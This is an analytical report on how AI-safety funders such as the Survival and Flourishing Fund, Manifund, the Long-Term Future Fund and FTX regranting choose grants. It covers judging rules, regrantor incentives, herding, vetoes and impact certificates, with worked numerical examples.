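The advice follows from the shape of the curves. By default, the value of each extra dollar falls in a straight line to zero at the last useful dollar, so an applicant that persuades a judge it could use $1m still looks half as good after receiving $500,000 as it did at the start. If P in the example convinces A that it could use $200,000, and the value of its first dollar stays the same, P's grant rises from $62,500 to $100,000, while R's falls to about $54,000 and Q's to about $46,000. If an honest applicant has a good use for $200,000 and no plans beyond that, a judge who enters $200,000 as the limit will give it less than that, and one who enters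 $400,000 to compensate will probably give it too much.

SFF was then planning to let Recommenders draw any curve that never rises. A Recommender could, for example, keep the value high up to $200,000 and then drop it sharply. This would remove the distortion caused by the straight line, but the $200,000 figure would still usually come from the applicant. Mowshowitz also noticed that large grants put pressure on organisations to spend the money, since a group that saves it may seem to need less next time. The Recommenders told a few grantees that they didn't need to hurry.

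Mowshowitz's more serious criticism was that the round had become a pass-or-fail test because money was plentiful. He thought that any single Recommender, if given the whole sum by Tallinn, would have returned a substantial part of it. The group came close to spending it all only by combining everyone's lists. An excited judge could still get an applicant more money, but in most cases a project needed only one judge to think it was better than nothing to get funded.

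In the worked example, this happens if A and B have $200,000 each. The software can then fund every project until more money stops being useful, so P and R get $100,000 each and Q gets $200,000. The size of a grant now depends only on how much money the project can use, not on how good it is, and Q, which neither judge liked best, gets the most. The "hold" option exists to prevent this. If both judges value saved money at a steady 3 per dollar, P and R get $70,000 each, Q gets $100,000, and the remaining $160,000 goes back to the Funder. This works only if judges are willing to set "hold" high enough.

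Because the bar was so low, Recommenders mostly looked for reasons to say no. According to Mowshowitz, they asked whether a project fitted a familiar cause, whether they knew and trusted the people, and whether it could backfire or felt uncomfortable in any way. These questions favour what he calls legible projects, whose path to impact is already familiar to judges. A policy group that planned to write papers about AI safety passed easily, while a strange project that would probably fail, the kind the champion rule is meant to fund, had a harder time. More than half of the money went to organisations with explicit ties to effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good.

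This is one person's account of one round, and Mowshowitz already had deep disagreements with effective altruism. But he praised the other Recommenders' care and good faith. A formula can turn disagreement into grants only if the judges disagree. Mowshowitz and one like-minded colleague changed some decisions at the margin, but felt they mostly failed to get their main concerns across.

SFF's later totals suggest that money has not become much scarcer within the process. Every main round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded SFF's estimate, and in 2025 the fund recommended $34.33m after expecting $10m to $20m. The estimates may just be cautious. But if Funders add money whenever Recommenders find more applications they like, applicants are not competing for a fixed sum, and applications are still judged more on whether they are better than nothing than on whether they are better than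 the alternatives.

In a later online exchange, another critic argued that the long application made sense for organisations but not for individual researchers, and that busy Recommenders could not assess dozens of technical proposals. Someone who works on the S-process replied that about four individuals had received money in the latest round, and that Speculation Grants already let Recommenders draw on the judgment of people they trust. The critic liked Speculation Grants but pointed out that each one still commits the panel to evaluating the applicant. SFF now requires independent researchers to find a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives the money for them, before they apply.

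Mowshowitz's decision to publish his reasons also gave one applicant a chance to reply, which applicants rarely get when Recommenders raise objections among themselves. He had passed on a complaint that the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which studies how to feed people after a catastrophe, overestimated the yearly risk of nuclear war by ignoring the decades in which none had happened. ALLFED replied that the study it used had already adjusted for those decades, and that adjusting again would count the same evidence twice.

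### Averages, tracks and pledges

SFF has since added features that change how much power a lone enthusiast has. One of them, a simulated judge called the Synthetic Mean Recommender, reduces that power. The software averages all the human Recommenders' curves with equal weight and uses the result to direct some of the money, as it does with any other judge's curves. If one of twelve Recommenders loves a project and the rest consider it worthless, the synthetic judge gives it only a twelfth of the enthusiast's score. A project that everyone finds fairly good does much better. In 2024 three organisations received recommendations from the synthetic judge alone. The largest recommendation was $97,000 for The Future Society, an AI policy group.

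The synthetic judge probably affects the totals less than its budget suggests. Suppose that in the worked example it controls a third of the $200,000 and puts all of it into Q, while A and B split the rest. Because Q is now well funded, A and B cut their own contributions to it from $37,500 to about $4,000 each and spend nearly all their money on their favorites. P, Q and R end up with the same amounts as before. The synthetic judge changes the result only when it controls more than 37.5% of the money, which is Q's share under ordinary turn-taking. In practice it directed 9% of SFF's recommendations in 2024, 10% in 2025 and 16% in 2026. The real panel is far more complicated than the example, but human judges can respond in the same way whenever they would have funded the popular projects anyway.

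The Freedom and Fairness Tracks, which SFF introduced in 2024, strengthen the champion rule by giving money to judges with different priorities. The Freedom Track funds work to stop AI from concentrating authority, including work on free speech, privacy and the independence of self-governing territories, according to the *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement*. The Fairness Track funds work to share AI's benefits and power over AI more widely, and to resist monopoly. Each has three Recommenders, and the Main Track has six. The table shows how much each group recommended in the main rounds from 2024 to 2026, using SFF's totals for the first two years and Manifund's record of the results for 2026.

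| Recommended by | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78m | $14.97m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $3.29m | $13.99m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2.26m | $1.80m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | $1.69m | $3.58m | $10.40m |
| Total | $19.01m | $34.33m | $63.13m |

The Fairness Track is the clearest example of what separate seats can do. In 2024 it gave nearly two thirds of its money to seven organisations that neither the other tracks nor the synthetic judge funded.

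The Freedom Track's growth is a poor measure of support for freedom projects, because Recommenders in any track can fund any eligible application, and many do. In 2025 the Freedom Recommenders directed $13.99m, but the applications that had asked for their attention received only $11.82m from all sources combined, so at least $2.2m of the Recommenders' money went to projects with no declared link to freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund acknowledged that so much funding across tracks made the tracks less meaningful. The totals better indicate how much the Funders trusted particular Recommenders. In 2026 the average Freedom Recommender directed $10.4m and the average Main Track Recommender $2.2m, a much wider gap than the twofold range Mowshowitz reported in 2021. Half of the money now depends on three judges, which gives them great power to champion projects and leaves less money for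 other judges' favorites.

Matching pledges, new in 2025, have the opposite effect. The Funder promises to match outside donations at an agreed rate, such as one or three dollars for each dollar an organization raises, up to a limit. Applicants who accept part of their grant in this form get a boost from the algorithm, which counts the outside money they will need to raise. SFF made about $9.7m of its 2025 recommendations as pledges, 28% of the total. A pledge pays nothing until somebody else gives, so it adds something like the second supporter that made the ten-judge rule much more accurate in the earlier calculation. But the second supporter may just be a loyal donor, and a group with few wealthy friends will find it harder to collect. Some of the Freedom Track's favorites received most of their recommended money as pledges. The share was 87% for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute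 and 98% for PIBBSS, which studies intelligent behavior in living and social systems and got nearly all its money through the Freedom Recommenders.

### Speculation Grants

SFF began making Speculation Grants in 2022, with about 20 people and $4m between them (SFF, *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*). It now has about 40 Speculators with a combined budget of roughly $20m (*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, 2025). Any one of them can approve a grant alone, sometimes within a week.

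These grants have also become the usual way into the main round. An applicant needs one to be sure of a place, and over 95% of the applications that Recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one. Recommenders can add other applications directly, but rarely do. Having 40 possible grantors helps an unusual project get in, since it needs only one of them to support it. To get more money, it then needs the support of at least one of the twelve Recommenders.

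If a Speculator gives a project *Y* dollars and SFF later recommends *Z* in the round, the project gets a further max(0, *Z* − *Y*). It keeps the first grant even if the Recommenders value the project much less than the Speculator did. In 2024 a laboratory at the Australian National University that studies machine intelligence and normative theory had already received a Speculation Grant of $480,000 when SFF recommended only $32,000 for its work. Such cases are the clearest examples of the champion rule, but they involve little money. Speculation Grants exceeded the round's later recommendations by $0.85m in 2024 and $0.59m in 2025. Those sums may leave out projects that Recommenders rejected entirely, since SFF lists only organisations it later recommended.

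The rule for refilling the budgets is more conservative. Suppose a Speculator called Alice has $200,000 and gives $50,000 to an institute. After the next round, the software uses the Recommenders' estimates (excluding Alice's, if she is one) to value the good done by the $50,000, counting the best dollar in the round as $1. If the result is $33,000 and Tallinn's settings triple it, Alice's budget rises by $99,000, from $150,000 to $249,000. At that rate, one successful grant pays for itself and about one worthless grant of the same size, which sounds a little like hits-based giving.

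The difference is that a later panel of Recommenders decides what counts as a hit. It meets within the year, too early to know whether a piece of research has succeeded, so Alice gains by predicting what its members will like. She doesn't know who they will be, but she will do well if at least one of them shares her tastes. If she keeps backing projects that no panel likes, even excellent ones, her budget will run out. SFF tells Speculators that they may spend money this way, but a Speculator who often does so will lose influence to those who predict the panel's choices.

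### The 2026 round and its dispute

SFF recommended $63.13m across 115 grants in its 2026 Main Round, more than double the top of its $14m to $28m estimate. Tallinn had been the only Funder in 2024 and 2025, but Moskovitz joined him for this round. Tallinn gave $34.10m, almost exactly what he gave in 2025, so Moskovitz's $29.03m accounts for the growth. Total funding rose by 84% from 2025, while the number of grants rose by 31%. Most of the increase therefore went into larger grants, with the average rising from about $390,000 to $549,000.

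The round also showed that others can overrule a champion after the software has finished. Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), which runs the process, claims the right to decline any grant it thinks would do more harm than good. SFF's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* (2026) describes the panel of nine outside organisations that SFC set up for cases where this was in dispute. They reviewed 30 to 35 proposed grants and gave each a positive or negative opinion, or abstained. SFC then decided which grants to make.

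SFC says the panel only gives advice, but it had told Speculators and Recommenders that the panel would vote and could veto grants. It later blamed this on internal confusion, for which its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, took responsibility. Manifund reports that Ashkie acknowledged a backlash from some of the judges, delays in decisions, and that SFC did not make a number of the grants judges had recommended. SFC also said it did not want to support people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI.

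There is a good case for a check of this kind, because the champion rule offers little protection against grants that do harm. The choice of panel is harder to defend. SFC invited organisations that it had funded or worked with before, and three of the four that agreed to be named (the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) received SFF recommendations in 2025. This meant established grantees were commenting on proposals from their own field, some of which may have come from rivals or critics. SFF's description of the panel includes no recusal rule like the one for Recommenders. SFC tells the judges how many opinions were positive and how many were negative, but only its own staff and the Funders learn who gave them.

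A test such as whether work will coarsen public debate could also rule out the advocacy a contrarian judge most wants to fund. Without a public list of the grants SFC declined, outsiders can't tell whether it mostly stopped reckless projects or unpopular ones.

A few days after publishing the results, SFF withdrew its recommendation to one independent researcher because of public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. The researcher had already received a Speculation Grant, but the Funders would not pay the rest of the money. SFF's rules allowed this, since its 2024 announcement had said that Funders could depart from the output of the S-process. The algorithm can direct money to an unusual project even if eleven Recommenders are unimpressed, but the donors or the company that sends the money can still block the grant.

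### Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who served alongside Mowshowitz in 2021 and helped design Speculation Grants, has kept most of the S-process in Lightcone Commons but wants it to move much faster. SFF closed applications for its 2026 round in April, announced results at the end of September and expected to pay by the end of the year. Lightcone Commons originally planned a round every three months and now aims for one every month. Habryka hopes to reach that pace in early 2027, with decisions taking two to three weeks on average. The first round closed in late August, and by 1 November, according to Manifund, Lightcone Commons had told at least one applicant the result but published no list of grants.

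Applying takes less work, because the platform imports proposals already written for Manifund, the Long-Term Future Fund and another site, grantmaking.ai. That should help small projects and newcomers, who are the least likely to fill in a long form for a grant they may not get. Frequent rounds also make it easier for a judge to wait. An SFF Recommender who is unsure about a project may have to choose between funding it now and leaving it without a main-round grant for a year, whereas a judge on a monthly cycle can ask a question and reconsider the project later. But judges on a monthly cycle have less time to hear one another's objections before making grants, and those discussions are the S-process's main defence against an enthusiastic judge who has overestimated a project.

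For urgent cases, Lightcone Commons gives budgets to invited "direct grantors", who can make grants alone between rounds. If the next round allocates money to the same project, the first part of it repays the grantor. This resembles a Speculation Grant, but the payoff is different. In SFF's example, Alice can nearly double her $50,000 if the panel loves her choice, which makes up for some failures. A direct grantor gets back at most what they spent, so their budget shrinks with every grant the next panel rejects and never grows. Unless donors top up the budgets of grantors who find unusual successes, the safest strategy will be to fund, a few weeks early, only projects the next panel would have funded anyway.

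## How do regrantors, open platforms and small funds decide?

Unlike a direct grantor on Lightcone Commons, a regrantor doesn't have to satisfy a later panel. The organisation holding the money pays the grant unless it objects, so which projects get funded depends heavily on who gets a budget and what that organisation checks.

### The FTX Future Fund's trial

The FTX Future Fund, which gave away money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, started the first large regranting program, also by far the biggest, in February 2022 with 21 regrantors. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022) sets out the rules. Each regrantor got a budget, typically between $250,000 and a few million dollars, which expired after six months. Regrantors had to find projects, deal with applicants and judge quality themselves. The fund's staff checked for possible harm, conflicts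 of interest and compliance with charity law before paying out a grant. Staff were less likely to approve a grant to an organisation that effective altruist donors already supported, because they mainly wanted to fund new things. The fund paid regrantors for their work but did not publish a list of them.

By mid-June 2022, the Future Fund had set aside more than $100m for over 100 regrantors. They had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31m, according to the staff's own assessment in *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead and colleagues, 2022). Staff usually answered regrantors within 72 hours. One regrantor had read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and offered to pay for full-time work on biosecurity. Staff approved the grant within a day, in time for the student to choose it over a law firm's offer.

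The staff preferred regranting to the open call they had also tried, which drew over 1,700 applications and led to 69 grants. Regranting took less than half as much of their time per dollar. Most of the regrantors' projects were new to the staff, and seemed about as good as those the staff found in other ways. But the staff estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without deferring much to the regrantor. So the regrantors mostly found projects that the staff would have liked if they had known about them. Only about $6m depended on trusting a regrantor's judgment over the staff's own, which is the kind of trust a contrarian project needs.

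The pay may have contributed to this, because it depended partly on whether the fund itself later supported the same project. Like the refill rule for Speculation Grants, this rewards a judge for predicting someone else's taste.

Beckstead and colleagues wrote only four months after launch and marked several of their verdicts as too early to tell. They had also let more than 60 people recommend grants without holding a budget, and had assigned people partly at random to either that role or one with a budget. That could have shown whether having their own budget changes what people fund. They planned a fuller review after the trial ended in the autumn, but in November FTX went bankrupt and the whole team resigned. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) quotes their letter, which warned that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments.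 Some grantees never got the money they were promised, and others tried to repay grants before anyone could order them to, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI, 2023). Because a single donor funded all of the program's more than one hundred judges, the bankruptcy put all their unpaid grants at risk at once.

### From budget to payment at Manifund

Manifund revived the model in 2023 with about a fiftieth of the money. An anonymous donor known as D, who had liked the Future Fund's program, provided $1.5m and chose five regrantors with budgets of up to about $400,000 each. Manifund chose 11 more and gave them about $50,000 each, mostly out of a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Many of the 11 had little or no grantmaking experience, and Manifund called the policy "hits-based delegating".

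The people with small budgets were more active. They started 11 grants from a pool of $400,000, while D's five people started five grants from $1.4m. Manifund's explanation was that D had picked well-credentialed, very busy people, and that $400,000 was too little to justify much of their time. The exception was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, who contributed to nine projects and got a bigger budget as a result.

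For 2025, Manifund raised $2.25m and announced ten regrantors with budgets of at least $100,000 each. It looks for people with good judgment, spare time and contacts that existing funders lack, and mostly avoids inviting people who are already grantmakers. Its public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*, shows 146 grants totalling $2.0m between April 2025 and June 2026, an average of about $14,000. Fourteen people made these grants, though two of them gave only $100 each. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, and Joel Becker of METR, which evaluates AI models, together directed about 40% of the money.

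A regrant on Manifund usually starts with a conversation. The regrantor knows someone with an idea or finds a proposal on the site, and the applicant posts a public description of the project and its budget. The regrantor then commits money and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff check that the grant is legal and charitable, which rules out political campaigns. Manifund can veto a grant for any reason but defers strongly to the regrantor. Regrantors may fund their own projects, but Manifund examines those grants more closely. After approval, the recipient can withdraw the money from their account on the site. In 2023 Manifund expected the process to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, and it now says an urgent grant can reach a bank account within a week of the regrantor's recommendation.

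Unlike the Future Fund, Manifund did not pay its first regrantors. Austin Chen, its founder, suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives. Manifund asks large donors for an extra 5% towards its running costs.

For 2026, Manifund hoped to raise between $2m and $5m. With the larger sum, it would give $200,000 each to 15 people with good records and $50,000 each to 20 others. It also invites people with at least $50,000 of their own to become self-funded regrantors. Many wealthy donors keep their charitable money in donor-advised funds, most of which will pay only registered charities. Manifund can pass that money on to an individual researcher or a company. Because self-funded regrantors give their own money, their grants, unlike the Future Fund's, do not depend on a single fortune. Some regrantors also invite applications. Marcus Abramovitch runs the $500,000 Falcon Fund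 on the site and aims to decide within about a week.

### Proposals in public

Anyone can donate to a project on Manifund, so an applicant can raise money without persuading a regrantor. In 2023 the site received 150 proposals through its open call, and about 40 individuals gave $95,000. Very few of them gave to a regrantor's budget, evidently because donors wanted to choose projects themselves.

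As on Kickstarter, a project can set a minimum, the smallest amount that would let it go ahead, and it collects nothing until commitments reach that figure. If the minimum is $40,000, eight people can each commit $5,000 without having to trust that the other seven will do the same. The rule also means that small donors need one another's agreement, while a regrantor with $100,000 can meet the same minimum alone. The sums can be small, as in an experimental market that Manifund ran in 2024, where backers brought 12 projects up to their minimums with about $50,000 in total.

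Donors can see who has already committed and what they wrote, which saves work. Nanda gave $8,000 towards a review of the whole field of AI safety, Chen mentioned it in a forum post, and Coefficient Giving paid for the rest. Donors can also look elsewhere when they see that a project is nearly fully funded, an adjustment the S-process makes in software.

The same visibility can cause herding. Suppose a project is as likely to be weak as strong, and each regrantor's own impression of it is right 70% of the time. The first two like it and fund it. A third has a bad impression, but with two good impressions against one bad one, the project still looks 70% likely to be strong. The third therefore funds it too, and so does everyone afterwards, whatever their own impression. A page that lists five donors may then reflect the judgment of only two. If the project is weak, the first two will both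 be wrong 9% of the time, and nobody after them will correct the mistake.

Much like this, Hubinger was the first to fund Timaeus, which studies how a model's internal structure develops during training, and two other regrantors added money because of that endorsement. Manifund presents this as a benefit of the program. Deferring to Hubinger may well have been sensible, since Hubinger had mentored one of the founders and knew the team, but it means the three grants did not reflect three separate assessments. According to *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*, Becker, who had one of the small budgets in 2023, was nearly always the first donor to the projects Becker backed. Most of these projects later got significant money from others, and several regrantors left comments agreeing with Becker's reasoning or deferring to it.

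Written reasons make herding less dangerous than the arithmetic suggests, because the third regrantor can see whether the second knew something new or just trusted the first. But they help only if people also write down their doubts. When a regrantor reads a proposal and declines it without comment, nobody else sees that decision, so the public record makes proposals look better liked than they were.

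Publicity also excludes some projects. Manifund advised people with sensitive proposals to apply to other funders, including the Long-Term Future Fund, which has since closed.

### Voting at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund also relied on part-time judges, but it had them vote. It assigned each application to one manager, the principal investigator, who gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund made the grant if the average passed a threshold. The fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) puts that threshold at 2.0 before November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023 and 2.9 after that, as donations fell and applications improved.

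Averaging scores reduces a champion's influence, and raising the threshold reduces it further. If one manager gives a strange project +5 and two colleagues give it +1, the average is 2.33, which would have passed the threshold in early 2022 but not a year later. But the colleagues' votes were optional, and if both were too busy to score the project, the champion's +5 alone would pass any of these thresholds. The rule could therefore work like a committee vote or much like the champion rule, depending on how many people had time to vote.

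*Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by the chair who stepped down in 2023, describes managers working between three and ten hours a week on top of other jobs. Applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. That year the fund made 263 grants averaging about $35,000. By then most applications went to only one manager, with the chair as a second reviewer. The chair thought the fund had changed from a "lively epistemic forum" into a "solitary grantmaking machine". The median applicant waited 29 days for a reply, but a few waited so long that the mean was 54. As one remedy, the chair considered turning the fund into a collection of independent regrantors, which it already somewhat resembled.

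The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF*, its outgoing lead explains that the managers had other work they thought more valuable, and that many other funders now make similar grants. The lead also describes friction with the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that was legally responsible for the money. Grants to individuals, companies and groups working near politics were often both the most exciting and the most legally or reputationally risky for the charity. Over time, the lead began to rule out ideas in advance because they would be hard for the charity to handle.

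This veto is less visible than the one in the SFF dispute. The charity did not have to refuse anything, because the judge had learned what was not worth proposing. A list of rejected grants would therefore understate how much a host organisation narrows the search. The AI Risk Mitigation (ARM) Fund, where some of the managers plan to continue, describes nearly the same scoring system in *Our grantmaking process*. It says almost all approved grants pass its legal checks, which could mean that the checks are light or that grantmakers already know what will fail them.

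The fund lacked people who wanted to spend their time giving its money away, and this was probably the immediate cause of the closure, rather than a shortage of money. Its giving had fallen from $5m or $6m a year to $1.2m in 2025, but according to Manifund it still had about $3.7m when it closed.

### Funds with one or a few judges

The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time head, the remedy the former chair had suggested. Lowe Lundin runs it with a seed grant of about $1m, and EA Funds expects most grants to be under $150,000. Anyone can apply at any time. The outgoing managers retired the old name because they thought the fund's record reflected particular people's judgment and the new team should earn its own. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) takes the same view and does not carry over the charity's evaluation of the old fund. So far the fund is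 not faster with a full-time head. It quotes six to eight weeks for a reply and warns that replies are currently slower than usual.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has no open application. JueYan Zhang looks for urgent gaps and has made over 150 grants since September 2023. Some were made through Manifund, and those average about $100,000. Zhang also uses tools most grantmakers lack, such as a $400,000 loan to the research lab Ink & Switch. An applicant Zhang has never heard of can do little except post a proposal on Manifund.

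BlueDot Impact, by contrast, takes very small requests from anyone. A Rapid Grant is worth up to $20,000, the form takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes five days on average. By November 2026 BlueDot had made 1,276 grants through this program and a larger one for people changing careers, nearly all of them in 2026. They total $9.15m, an average of about $7,000 each. SFF and Manifund, which use many judges, made 232 grants between them in 2025. So a small team with a short form can try many things with small grants, without needing many judges, though its taste will shape every grant.

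grantmaking.ai, a project within Manifund, shows what happens when the form is open and the money is fixed. Its first round had $1m from one donor, Anton Makiievskyi, and received 581 applications. Reviewers screened out 143 and endorsed 91, and 33 projects got money, an average of $30,303 each. That is 6% of applicants, against 30% at the Long-Term Future Fund in its busiest year and 4% in the Future Fund's open call. The reviewers endorsed nearly three times as many projects as the round could pay for, so the budget limited this round more than any shortage of things to fund.

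The table sets these routes beside the S-process. A dash marks an unknown.

| Route | Judges | Can one act alone? | Grant size | Speed | What is public | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-process, 2026 | 12 | Yes, with their share | $549,000 on average | 6–8 months | Results | Funders, SFC |
| Speculation Grants | About 40 | Yes | – | Sometimes a week | Some results | – |
| FTX regranting, 2022 | Over 100 | Yes | Two thirds under $50,000 | 72 hours | Some grants, no list of regrantors | Fund staff |
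| Manifund regranting, 2025 | 14 | Yes | $14,000 on average | 1–2 weeks | Everything | Manifund |
| Manifund open donations | Anyone | Yes, if they can meet the minimum | Up to $500,000 per project | Days, once funded | Everything | Manifund |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2022–23 | Part-time committee | Often, with the chair's check | $35,000 on average | 29 days (median) | Most grants | Host charity |
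| Transformative AI Fund | 1 full-time head | – | Mostly under $150,000 | 6–8 weeks | Grants list, reports promised | Host charity |
| AISTOF | 1 | Yes | About $100,000 on Manifund | – | Grants made on Manifund | – |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Staff | – | Up to $20,000 | 5 days | Running total | BlueDot |
| grantmaking.ai, round one | Reviewers | – | $30,000 on average | – | Results | – |

The speeds are not quite comparable. BlueDot's time is measured from when the applicant sends the form, while a regrant's is measured from when the regrantor recommends it, which leaves out the weeks an applicant may have spent looking for a regrantor.

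### Are part-time grantmakers worth having?

The argument that many people's first $100,000 will do more good than a professional's last $100,000 can hold even if the professional is the better grantmaker. Suppose a professional with $10m works down a list of projects, from some that do 10 units of good per dollar to some that do 2. A regrantor knows of one $100,000 opportunity that the professional has missed, worth 4 units per dollar. The regrantor would do worse with the whole $10m, but moving $100,000 from the bottom of the professional's list to the regrantor doubles the good it does. The argument gets stronger as large foundations grow, because they have to go further down their lists.

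It also implies that budgets should stay small, because the same regrantor may have no second idea worth more than 2 and would then do worse than the professional. Manifund, however, gives its best regrantors more money. By the end of the 2025 cycle Nanda had directed about $450,000, more than four times the usual starting budget. That may be good delegation, but the argument for it is that Nanda has good judgment, which is also the usual reason for hiring a professional.

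The most common complaint is that regrantors leave their budgets unspent, but this does little harm if someone else can use the money later. If regrantors are useful because they occasionally have useful knowledge, they should make no grants when they have none. By June 2022, more than half of the Future Fund's regrantors had made no grants, though most had held their budgets for only about ten weeks. Three of the ten people Manifund announced for 2025 made none of that cycle's 146 grants. One was Aidan O'Gara, a Longview grantmaker whom Manifund had invited partly to make grants that Longview might be unwilling to endorse in public.

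A deadline interferes with this. In the last weeks of 2023, several of D's regrantors spent most of what they had left. Manifund concluded that the best opportunities had probably not all turned up in December. The recommendations also exceeded the budget, so Manifund had to refuse two grants it would normally have approved. The 2025 cycle had no such rush, and only about 13% of the money went out in its final three months.

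Regrantors also don't always look for projects that other funders miss. Manifund advises them to make local, small and fast grants, and says it is less excited about organisations that have already raised $1m. Yet the largest recipient in the 2025 cycle was Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI. Nanda asked it to apply and gave $200,000. Four colleagues brought the total to $365,000 in the same month, which was 18% of the cycle's money. Marius Hobbhahn gave about half of his remaining budget to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs several of the field's main websites and a conference venue, though he said the budget was not meant for this. The Future Fund's staff could push back when a regrantor chose a familiar organisation, but Manifund mostly leaves the choice to the regrantor.

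Regrantors also vary in skill. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* praises some of Manifund's choices of regrantor and calls others very bad, including a founder of a company that aims to automate the economy. It argues that Manifund gives too much weight to a high profile and too little to whether someone understands the problem. It also warns applicants that people with budgets might never read their proposals. Chen replied that critics should judge regrantors by their grants, and that Manifund is less pessimistic about AI than the reviewer. The second point matters more, because the reviewer and Chen disagree about what would make AI safe, and whoever chooses the regrantors largely decides which view guides the grants. Independent regrantors can still produce a narrow portfolio if one organisation with one outlook picked them all.

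The shortage of time is harder to address. Manifund would like regrantors to spend at least five hours a month regranting. At that minimum, someone who makes ten grants a year has about six hours for each, including finding it and writing it up. In the discussion of the former chair's post, another former manager of the Long-Term Future Fund described people with very little time, little support and a fair amount of power, who moved money mainly within their own social circles. That manager wanted more full-time staff, even if they had less expertise. The fund's last lead disagreed, arguing that full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work that informs their deep views.

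When Manifund launched its program, a commenter who had served on the Long-Term Future Fund proposed a compromise: a shared back office with one full-time person who would look into applicants and pass the findings to every regrantor. Chen was open to the idea but wondered whether it would leave regrantors with anything to do except scout for opportunities, though according to the Future Fund's figures, scouting was most of what its regrantors added.

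## Can paying for results afterwards reward contrarian research?

Regrantors and foundation staff both have to guess which research will turn out well. Retroactive funding pays for work after its results are known, so a funder only has to recognise a success. That could suit contrarian research, because a funder who thought an idea hopeless can still pay for it once it has worked. But researchers need money before they have results.

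To get around this, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed impact certificates, which are tradable claims to the credit for a project. Anyone who does something good can issue one, and users of the system treat owning it as equivalent to having done the work. A philanthropist should therefore be willing to pay as much for a certificate as they would have paid to make the project happen.

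### From shares to a payout

Scott Alexander's *Impact Markets* (2022) works through the practical details. A researcher splits the credit for a project into shares and offers them to investors, who pay only if all the shares sell, much like donors to a Manifund project with a minimum. The researcher uses the money to do the work. If the project succeeds, a charitable funder, called the final buyer, decides what it was worth and buys the shares at that price. If it fails, the investors lose their money.

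This helps when investors know more than the final buyer. Alexander imagines malaria charities that each need $1m, a quarter of which will succeed and do $5m of good. A funder who can't tell them apart must spend $4m for each success, while an investor who picks winners half the time spends only $2m. If they agree on any price between those figures for a successful certificate, both come out ahead. The investor plays the part of the informed judge behind a contrarian project, but risks their own money and profits from being right. (Refilling a Speculator's budget is a mild version of the same idea, except that the panel decides before anyone knows the results.)

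The scheme adds much less when everyone already agrees that a project is good. The first buyers of its shares then make a large profit without knowing anything others didn't, and the charitable funder pays more than it would have for an ordinary grant. In theory, then, certificates should be most useful for projects that informed people disagree about.

### Pricing a long shot

Suppose a strange piece of mathematics has a 5% chance of producing a result worth $1m to a final buyer. The expected payout is $50,000. An investor who wants an expected payout of twice their investment, to cover the risk and the wait, will pay $25,000 for the whole certificate.

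That price assumes that the buyer will certainly pay for a success. In practice the buyer may have run out of money or changed priorities, or may look at the finished work and not see why it matters. The price then becomes

5% × $1m × (chance a buyer can still pay) × (chance the buyer recognises the success) ÷ 2

The table uses invented chances for two projects that are equally likely to succeed and would be equally valuable.

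| Project | Buyer can still pay | Buyer recognises success | Price of the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any project, with a certain buyer | 100% | 100% | $25,000 |
| Conventional project | 70% | 90% | $15,750 |
| Contrarian project | 70% | 20% | $3,500 |

The contrarian project raises less than a quarter as much as the conventional one. It would need a promised payout of about $7.1m to raise $25,000.

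Slow research is also at a disadvantage. An investor who wants to double their money in three years needs a return of about 26% a year. If the results take six years, the same annual return means quadrupling their money, which halves every price in the table.

A buyer could realistically be unable to pay when the time comes. In July 2022, Alexander gave Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund as examples of funders big enough to buy every good certificate. The Future Fund collapsed four months later. If a buyer promises a fixed sum, there is also a risk that investors will together spend more on shares than the buyer will pay out. If the buyer sets aside $1m and investors buy $1m of shares, they break even on average, but if others then buy another $9m of shares, the average investor gets back a tenth of their money. Capping the number of shares on sale would prevent this, but it would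 also limit how much research the market can fund.

### The Impact Purchase

Christiano and the researcher Katja Grace tried the idea in 2015 with a scheme called the Impact Purchase, which they announced in *USD10k of experimental EA funding*. They bought finished work from the people who had done it. The first round drew eight submissions, and *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) records two purchases. Christiano and Grace paid $600 for half of a blog post by Ben Kuhn on whether donation matching works, and $400 for 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organising parties to mark the end of an online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

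Even these small purchases took a lot of guesswork. Christiano and Grace estimated that fully understanding donation matching would be worth $6,000 a year to the effective altruism community, that the post provided a thirtieth of that understanding, and that the benefit would last three years, which made the post worth $600. They did not try to value three of the other submissions, including mentoring and teaching, partly because the effects were hard to measure or to separate from other people's work.

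Buyers could also value the same work very differently. In the third round, Christiano and Grace bought a small share of the work of founding an effective altruism group in Melbourne at a price that valued the whole at $119,000, while Owen Cotton-Barratt bought a share at a price that valued it at $50,000.

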